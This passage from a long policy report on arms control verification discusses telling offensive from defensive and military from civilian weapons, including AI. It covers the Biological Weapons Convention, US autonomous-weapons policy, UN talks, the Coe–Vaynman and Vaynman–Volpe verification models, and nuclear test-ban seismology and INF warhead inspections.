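The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from countries with a few missiles. It later deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to blunt a major Russian attack. Russia still objected, partly because the system could grow. How threatening a missile defense looks to another country depends on its size relative to the forces that country would have left after a first strike, and that ratio can change even if the interceptors' design stays the same.

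### Judging by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that they can't justify by protective or other peaceful purposes. It separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Lawyers call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion.

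The chemical and biological committee of 1932 had reasoned in much the same way. It concluded that chemicals become weapons only through how people use them, and it refused to draw up a list because a definition had to cover substances nobody had discovered yet. A purpose test doesn't restrict hospitals or vaccine makers, and it still applies when the technology changes.

Its weakness is that outsiders have to judge why somebody is doing something. The Soviet delegation argued in 1932 that banning the use of gas in wartime was less important than banning preparations for chemical warfare in peacetime. The 1972 convention does forbid preparations, but preparing to defend against germs can look very much like preparing to use them. A laboratory needs a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine against it. Testing detectors may require spraying a similar microbe into the air, and finding out whether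 an altered strain could defeat existing vaccines may require making that strain.

In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all of it was defensive research, and it may well have been. Some arms control specialists thought the bomb in particular went beyond what the Biological Weapons Convention allows. If another country had been caught doing the same things in secret, American analysts would have had good reason to be suspicious.

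The convention has no inspectorate to settle such cases. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefense and commercial secrets. The Soviet Union had run a vast weapons program for much of the time the convention had been in force, partly under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat.

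The quantity of a material can reveal its purpose. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals needed only around 200 kilograms a year. The inspectors compared the amount with the stated use because the medium was an ordinary medical product, and testing it could not have disproved Iraq's claim. In 1995 Iraq admitted to having had an offensive program.

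### Autonomous weapons in American policy

Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Defensive versions are decades old. The Phalanx gun on many warships, for example, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor might have only seconds to react.

American policy makes special allowance for such systems. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. It waives this extra review for some defensive systems, which still go through the ordinary approval process. To qualify, a system must meet all of the following conditions:

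- A human operator supervises it.
- It selects and attacks only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people.
- It serves local defense against attacks that leave little time to react or that come in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

A separate exemption covers supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed craft on operations.

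The directive therefore describes a defensive job by its target, place and circumstances, without having to classify any weapon as defensive. The exemption has also grown. In an earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive, it covered only the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. Since 2023, the exempt weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects, and what it protects no longer has to have anyone aboard. As interceptors and sensors spread across a network, it becomes harder to say where local defense ends.

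This exemption has serious limits as a model for arms control negotiators. It applies to systems "intended to be used" in certain ways, but officials record that intention in internal documents, so a foreign observer would see only a gun on a deck. The exemption also sets no conditions on the larger operation. A ship on its way to bombard a coast may use its Phalanx for local defense, much as Egypt used its missiles in 1973. Weapons outside the exemption are still allowed, but they need more signatures.

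The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, and its treatment of targeting software is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that assigns targets to drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and attack targets without an operator. Its main example is Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up to show Ukrainian soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Delta now includes drone coordination, live video with AI analysis and commercial satellite feeds. These functions would be useful for defending a trench or attacking one.

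In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update yet, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted possible elements of an agreement. Its working text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would have states ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. One way is to limit what types of targets the weapon can attack, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many attacks it can carry out autonomously.

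None of these limits mentions offense or defense, because the laws of war apply equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting. A country repelling an invasion has to spare civilians just as the invader does. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines "attacks" as acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offense or in defense.

Limits on how long, where and against what a weapon may operate could affect attackers more than defenders. A weapon allowed to operate for only a few minutes, near a fixed site and against incoming missiles, would be of little use for conquest. If such limits became binding and states could verify them, they might separate some defensive systems from offensive ones without anyone having to define either word. Looser limits would do much less to separate them, because a swarm of drones allowed to search twenty square miles for tanks over several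 hours could support an invasion or stop one.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states reached consensus on a text in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it was joining on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

The convention's review conference then met in Geneva and, on November 21, gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument. They must also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted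 the missed opportunity, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The decision does not prohibit any weapon or set any limit. The conference president said the coming work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The experts may therefore be able to distinguish prohibited weapons from permitted ones without deciding which weapons are defensive.

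### Five levels at which to draw a line

The cases above involve distinctions between offensive and defensive at different levels. Some concern the weapon itself, others its configuration, its deployment, a particular act or the purpose behind it. An observer needs different evidence at each level.

| Level | Example of a line | What an observer would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | No tanks above 20 tons | The thing itself, and enough of its design to measure it |
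| **Configuration** | No mode in which the weapon picks its own targets | The software, settings and connected parts, and whether they stay the same |
| **Deployment** | Early-warning radars only at the border, facing outward | Where the systems are, how many there are and what surrounds them |
| **Act** | Incendiary shells only against aircraft | What the system did, to what target and on whose orders |
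| **Purpose** | Germs only for protective or other peaceful ends | Plans, orders and reasons, or activities that the stated reason cannot explain |

Technical research has had its clearest successes with physical objects, which inspectors can weigh, count and photograph. An AI model is hard to classify as offensive or defensive in itself, because the same weights can serve so many uses. Researchers might change this through capability removal, training or altering a model so that it lacks a particular ability, such as writing working attack code. Inspectors could then test whether the model lacks that ability. The classification would be reliable only if the removal was thorough and the owner couldn't easily restore the ability.

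Configuration matters more for AI than it did for tanks. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Turning such a weapon from a permitted system into a prohibited one may take almost no time, money or effort. Research on attestation, in which a device issues a cryptographically signed statement about the hardware or software it is running, could help. But a check only shows what the weapon is running at that moment, so inspectors would need frequent checks or a design that makes changes slow and obvious.

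Satellites can often show where missiles and radars are, but not which sensors, networks and weapons an AI system is connected to or how many copies are running. Records from the chips and data centers involved could fill part of that gap, if the owner agreed to share them and couldn't falsify them. Whole forces also differ most at the level of deployment, so these records would probably help more to distinguish offensive from defensive preparations than a better description of any single model would.

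The obvious tool for checking how a weapon was used is a log that nobody can alter without being detected. It could show that the weapon attacked only incoming missiles, stayed inside its permitted area and stopped on time. This would help to enforce the kinds of limits being discussed in Geneva. But a log records only what has already happened, and a state worried about a surprise attack needs to know before it happens. A state with a perfect record of defensive use could also still be planning to use the weapon offensively.

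Technical research can reveal less about purpose than about the other levels. Much of the evidence is in government documents that outsiders never see. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and the new text envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public version dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but a rival couldn't learn from examining the software whether that will remain the policy. Interpretability research might show what a model has learned to do, but not what its owners will use it for. At best, technical tools can uncover facts that don't fit a government's explanation, as with the growth medium in Iraq, and people still have to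 judge the rest.

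## What inspectors must see and what states must hide

Most of the checks described so far work only if a government lets outsiders look at its weapons, laboratories or computers. A government may refuse even when it is keeping its promises, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons will see other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms agreements.

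They ask why rivals don't agree on whatever settlement an arms race would lead to and save the money, which is possible in principle. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each rival expects the other to cheat in secret. But a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and inspectors cost very little compared with weapons. So fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, and it remains unclear why states won't let the inspectors in.

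### Enough monitoring and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states disagree over something they can divide, such as territory. One of them, here called the builder, could develop a new weapon. The other, the watcher, wants to know whether it is doing so. In each period the watcher either offers a division or takes a step that uses up resources, such as arming itself or attacking. The builder decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work on the weapon in secret. Without a deal, the builder will work on the weapon, because having it would force the watcher to offer more.

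A deal has to leave the builder with no reason to cheat. This requires that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where:

- τ is the chance that monitoring reveals secret work that has not yet succeeded;
- λ is the chance that the work produces the weapon within one period, and k is what the work costs;
- G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the watcher caught and punished it;
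- S is what the two states together gain from having a deal;
- δ, a number below 1, reflects that both value the future somewhat less than the present.

The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating, and the left side is its expected loss. The watcher can offer a reward of up to S for keeping the deal, and it withdraws the reward if it detects the work or if the weapon appears. Better monitoring makes the builder more likely to lose the reward, so there is a minimum level of monitoring, τₘᵢₙ, that deters cheating.

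The deal must also be safe for the builder. This requires that

1 + δW(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W(τ) is what the watcher could expect from a war or an arms race after learning the builder's weak points through monitoring. The terms after it are what the builder could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly, where N is its position with the weapon and V is its position with neither weapon nor deal. The right side is the value of what they are disputing over all periods, and the 1 is its value in the current period, when the builder has already accepted a division. If the two states together could get more by breaking the deal than there is to share, no division will keep both of them in it. W rises as monitoring becomes more revealing, so there is also a highest safe level of monitoring, τₘₐₓ.

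Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough monitoring from outside. If they don't, a deal with inspections exists only when

τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ

A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that would deter cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 60% chance of detection would deter that state from cheating, and that it could safely allow monitoring with a 75% chance of detection. Any level between the two would support a deal. If the state found a way to finish the weapon faster, the chance of detection needed to deter it might rise to 80%. There would then be no deal, although both states would still prefer one to an arms race.

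Jervis and Glaser put great weight on whether a rival is greedy, but it hardly matters in this model, because the watcher responds to what the builder does and doesn't have to guess why. If monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Deals fail because monitoring also reveals other things, and the watcher cannot promise not to use them.

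The model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses violations but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would make little difference, but that the more common they are, the harder a deal is to sustain, because honest states get punished too. A tool that often mistook civilian software for military software could therefore wreck an agreement even if it caught every violation.

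### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security agency that had hidden the weapons programs. That agency also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors could not have searched the places that mattered most without learning how to get past Saddam's guards. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

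Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies could easily watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so monitoring them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany, and the British did not want the French to see how poorly equipped Britain was to honor it.

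Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have avoided the problem. Nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the economy would have lost its trucks. A cap on the size of every AI model would similarly remove the need to tell military models from civilian ones, but the economy would lose the larger models.

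The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that governments can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at nearly any missile site, and then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Later it proposed terms that both sides could accept. Inspectors would have access to a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked.

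Better measurement was only part of the reason. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A government that says inspections would endanger it may be right, mistaken, or looking for an excuse. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because, in most of these cases, Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said and wrote about it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of why adversaries choose to negotiate at all ahead of verification.

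### Military or civilian

In a later paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They start from Jervis's idea that agreements are easier when outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, but they distinguish military from civilian uses instead. Nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, and a state can prepare a military version under cover of the civilian one, a problem Jervis's theory did not address.

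They judge how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses by four attributes:

- Physical properties, such as size and shape. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no cargo ship carries, while many microbes with both peaceful and military uses look the same in either role.
- The development path, meaning whether the military and civilian versions need different equipment and methods.
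- The deployment pattern. By the 1970s both superpowers launched spacecraft from large, well-known sites above ground and kept their missiles in isolated underground silos.
- The speed of conversion from civilian to military use. This is one part of the conversion cost, the time, money and effort needed to turn a permitted system into a prohibited one.

When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors face a detection problem: they have difficulty gathering enough information to notice a violation.

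Vaynman and Volpe's other variable is integration, or how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. They judge it by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. Integration creates a disclosure problem, the risk that inspections reveal secrets beyond what the agreement covers. Inspectors checking that a factory makes no armed drones might also learn about the power systems of its commercial drones, the weak points of unarmed military drones, and how many drones the country could build in a war. Inspections reveal much less when a technology is not widely used.

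Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can tell military from civilian uses** | Neither problem is serious. Examples are long-range missiles after 1970 and the first satellites (2 episodes). | Disclosure is a serious but manageable problem. Examples are warships, aircraft and tanks (16 episodes). |
| **Outsiders cannot tell military from civilian uses** | Detection is a serious problem that inspections can often solve. Examples are nuclear and chemical technology (6 episodes). | Both problems are severe. Examples are cyber weapons, recent drones, and space technology since 1970 (5 episodes). |

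Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right situation the "dead zone."

### Twenty-four technologies

To test this scheme, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every weapon and weapon platform states have used since the industrial revolution. They arrived at 24 technologies and checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They counted five technologies twice because these had changed enough over time, which gives 29 episodes.

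Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study of each episode and gave it an overall score of high or low on each variable. Their codebook lists questions to ask but has no formula for combining the answers, so they had to judge which attributes mattered most. Air defense, for example, uses radar and rockets, which both have many civilian uses, and NASA built scientific rockets with leftover motors from anti-aircraft missiles. They still scored air defense as easy to tell apart from similar civilian technology, because it needs guided missiles, unusually precise radar and a large support network.

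The results broadly fit the theory. The superpowers reached agreements on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit while those technologies were in the theory's most favorable category. For technologies that were easy to recognize but widely used, states often relied on their own intelligence services or restricted where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice, for example, limited checks on arriving weapons to designated ports of entry. Other technologies had few uses but no clear line between military and civilian ones. Of these, nuclear, chemical and early biological technology produced agreements, while early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles did not. In the dead zone, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

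### Nuclear plants and spacecraft

Nuclear technology shows how states can overcome the detection problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a state can take most of the steps toward a weapon within a civilian program. American officials concluded in the 1950s that outsiders would need full access to plants to be sure no one was using them to make weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore combined a ban on acquiring weapons with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

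States without nuclear weapons accepted these inspections largely because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

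The superpowers had a harder time with anti-satellite weapons. Their talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 all failed. In the early years of spaceflight, American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. But by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon, but they couldn't think of a way to prove this.

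Close inspection might have resolved the question, but by then satellites were also guiding ships, supporting ordinary military units and serving businesses. The Reagan administration told Congress in a 1984 report that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that disclosing information about American spacecraft could create an unacceptable risk.

In the same years, the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles (June 1979) and the one on intermediate-range missiles (1987), so mutual hostility can't fully explain their failure to agree on space weapons. But they may also have wanted a space agreement less. The Reagan administration was testing an anti-satellite missile and hoped to put missile defenses in orbit, so it had reasons to refuse even a ban it could have verified.

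### How much the coding can prove

People can agree on the facts about a technology and still rate it differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier weapons, rates civilian and military nuclear technology as separable because power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as indistinguishable because the same plants can make material for both. If they moved nuclear technology to the top-left situation in the table, their theory would no longer explain why it needed such intrusive inspections.

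Vaynman's two papers also explain the same events in different ways. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that describes how different Soviet missiles and space launchers had become. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from one pair of negotiations which mattered more.

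Parts of the theory are also hard to refute. Under the theory, states should reach no agreements in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is one, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because nobody can verify it. How well outsiders can tell uses apart may also depend partly on whether states want to cooperate. Governments decide where to put their missiles and whether to build them in separate factories, so a government that wants an agreement can make its forces easier to recognize.

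The documents are stronger evidence than the scores. They show that officials worried about detection and disclosure while deciding what to propose, and that for space technology these worries grew as the technology changed. The two problems therefore probably blocked or shaped particular agreements. The documents are much weaker evidence of how often these problems decide the outcome, or of what will happen with a new technology. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology determines whether states cooperate.

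### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable" challenges. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell which kind it was. They also expect AI to be part of so many weapons and products that states will fear what even a limited inspection could reveal. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it applies the same theory, so it is not independent evidence.

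The prediction about integration looks correct so far. Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI companies as increasingly embedded in national defense. It reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, and launched GenAI.mil, a platform for secure generative AI, in December 2025.

However, the prediction goes beyond the data. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons or form parts of them, such as electricity and semiconductors. States have rarely wanted to limit these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is. Much of AI belongs to this group, so AI's arms control record may differ from that of drones or satellites for reasons unrelated to inspection.

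A single score may also hide differences between the stages of building and using a large AI model. Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, borrows the two variables in *The GPT Dilemma* but rates how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses at each stage. The inputs get the lowest ratings. Algorithms score "very low" and data "low", since the same methods and text serve any purpose. Computing power scores slightly higher because large data centers are easier to track, though a cluster built for climate research could also run military simulations.

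The more general a model is, the harder it is for outsiders to tell offensive from defensive uses by examining its capabilities. A little extra training on military data can also adapt a civilian model to military use. An inspector might learn more from that extra data than from the pre-training data, because the extra data is far smaller and more specific.

The ratings improve once a model becomes part of a larger system, to "medium" for software and "high" for hardware. Hickey's example is the American Aegis missile defense system, which works against short- and medium-range missiles but poorly against longer-range ones. The United States could therefore plan in 2009 to deploy it against Iranian missiles without greatly alarming Russia. A more general model might learn to track other kinds of missile, but Aegis would still need different hardware to stop them.

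At Hickey's last stage, deployment, the answer depends on how specialized the military versions are and how quickly civilian improvements reach the armed forces. Military use of these models was very limited when Hickey wrote, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

Hickey therefore recommends limiting weapons platforms rather than models, because inspectors can count missiles and drones without reading any code. But such limits would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no special hardware, and Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon is running. The ratings are also one author's judgment, not based on a set of past cases. Still, they suggest that negotiators have more options than a single score for all of AI would imply.

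Hickey also argues that states must tell military from civilian uses before they can tell offensive from defensive ones, because nobody can call a data center offensive or defensive without knowing what it is for. That seems right for ingredients such as chips and data. But knowing that a system is military does not establish whether it is for attack or whether a treaty permits it.

### When the country is hard to read

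How easily others can tell a country's military activities from its civilian ones may depend on the country as much as on the technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a thesis at the University of Oxford, adds that it depends on how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. If a government can order any company to help its army, a foreign observer gains little by learning that a chip went to a civilian buyer.

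Kot uses this idea to explain American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States approved sales of technology to China for civilian use but refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. As the Chinese government drew companies and the army closer together, American officials found it harder to tell the two kinds of sale apart. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. They said they were aiming at China's military, but to many observers the controls looked like an attack on its economy.

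Kot warns that a single case can't establish the theory. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a government that already fears China will be quicker to suspect Chinese companies of military ties. Chatham House warns that the growing ties between technology companies and armed forces could deepen distrust between states. Chinese officials have as much reason to wonder about American AI companies as American officials have to wonder about Chinese ones, and technical research can do little to settle those doubts.

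### What research would have to change

Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could hand the monitoring to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Agreements should also be easier to reach between open societies, which have fewer secrets to lose, but researchers can't change how open a society is.

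They could, however, reduce how much information inspectors need. Better sensors might catch violations from outside, as satellites did for missile silos. Designers could also make military AI systems look different from civilian ones, and Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed marking them. If civilian systems took longer to convert to military use, inspectors would have more time to notice, so less intensive monitoring would deter cheating.

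Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 proposal, returned to the problem in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Brundage doubted that signs visible from outside would be enough to show whether computing power was being used for civilian or military purposes, but had some hope for combinations of hardware and software checks.

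The alternative is to reduce what an inspection reveals, so that the watcher's advantage, W in the model, grows more slowly as monitoring improves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the engineering task as separating evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. For example, an inspector might learn that a data center had stayed within an agreed limit without learning what it was training or for whom. The inspected state would also need a way to check that nothing else had leaked.

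## When measurement research made limits checkable

Research has sometimes reduced how much inspectors need to see or how much an inspection reveals. The best-documented examples come from nuclear arms control, where scientists worked on detecting underground tests, telling one missile from another, and confirming that a warhead is real.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In July 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They thought they could detect explosions in the air or the ocean fairly easily. Underground tests were harder, because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the experts had data from only one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

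They accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should push the ground up at every monitoring station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement should be downward at some stations. This method failed because the wave often grows out of the ground's constant background tremor so gradually that nobody can say which way it moved first (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

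Depth is a better guide because nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometers down, so any seismic event that deep must be an earthquake. But early depth estimates could be badly wrong. In December 1961 the United States set off a nuclear device about 350 meters below New Mexico. The depth estimated from seismic data was about 130 kilometers, which would have led to the explosion being classified as an earthquake.

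To tell shallow earthquakes from explosions, seismologists compare body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the surface. In the early 1960s, several researchers noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes with body waves of the same size. In data from Nevada, the earthquakes averaged about 0.8 higher on the logarithmic surface-wave magnitude scale, which means their surface waves were about six times as large (10^0.8). In a study that Richards and Zavales cite, depth and location identified 90% of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes, and comparing the waves classified the rest.

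*Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, by Xu, Ni and colleagues, reports that the method missed some North Korean tests. Analysts therefore also use other methods, such as comparing two types of body waves, which Bowers and Selby (2009) list among the four main ways of identifying explosions.

### Three inspections or seven

The wave comparison came too late to help the negotiators, whose estimates were far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. Also in 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates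 asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat. Cavities later turned out to be much less practical than Latter's theory had suggested.

Because of these doubts, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would be spies. John F. Kennedy asked for eight to ten visits a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. As Daley points out in War on the Rocks, neither came from a seismologist. Even if the two governments had agreed on a number, the US Senate might well have rejected the treaty.

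In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests and had no verification provisions, since each side could watch for banned tests with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

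The failure of the talks helped transform seismology. Before 1960, American seismologists received about $0.7 million a year in federal funding. A government panel recommended roughly $18 million a year for improvements, plus $12 million in each of two years for test explosions, and Congress provided about that much. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

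Better monitoring later supported stricter limits. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. To check the cap, each side had to work out an explosion's yield from its magnitude, but the relationship depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give formulas that researchers later found for the two main test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

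Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Soviet site in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

By these formulas, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada formula would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and the difference between the sites was central to the dispute over whether they were right. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site. The treaty finally took effect in 1990, with new provisions for on-site measurements.

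In 1996 negotiators finished a treaty that bans all nuclear tests. Its monitoring network includes 170 seismic stations, and one of them, in Australia, identified all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to Zimo's *Australski stručnjak upozorava svijet*. But the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

Very small explosions are still hard to identify. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan recorded about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a Norwegian expert said the waves were consistent with an explosion but too weak to prove one. China denies the accusation. According to Moise's *O explozie detectată seismic indică un posibil test nuclear al Chinei*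 (2026), the treaty's organization says that its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these signals were well below that. A visit to the site might help settle the matter, but Russian diplomats noted in a statement reported by TASS that the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Governments are again arguing about what inspectors could add to the seismic data, as they did in 1963, but the explosions in question are now far smaller.

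### One warhead or three

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two had similar first stages and traveled in canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that SS-25 canisters might contain SS-20s. However, the SS-20 carried three warheads, while the SS-25 carried only one.

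Warheads that contain plutonium give off neutrons, which pass through a canister's walls. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured three-warhead and single-warhead missiles at Soviet bases while their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, these readings became the benchmark for later inspections. If a reading at a converted base was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. Both sides recorded the data.

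The method revealed little because the detector counted neutrons without measuring their energy. Both governments feared that energy readings would give away details of the warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993). They also rejected gamma-ray detectors, because gamma rays can identify particular materials. Even proposals to scramble the sensitive part of the gamma-ray data met with skepticism, since somebody might secretly recover it later.

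A simple count is also easier to fool. Bulky materials rich in hydrogen block neutrons, so shielding might make three warheads look like one. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing one canister at random and having it opened, whatever its reading.

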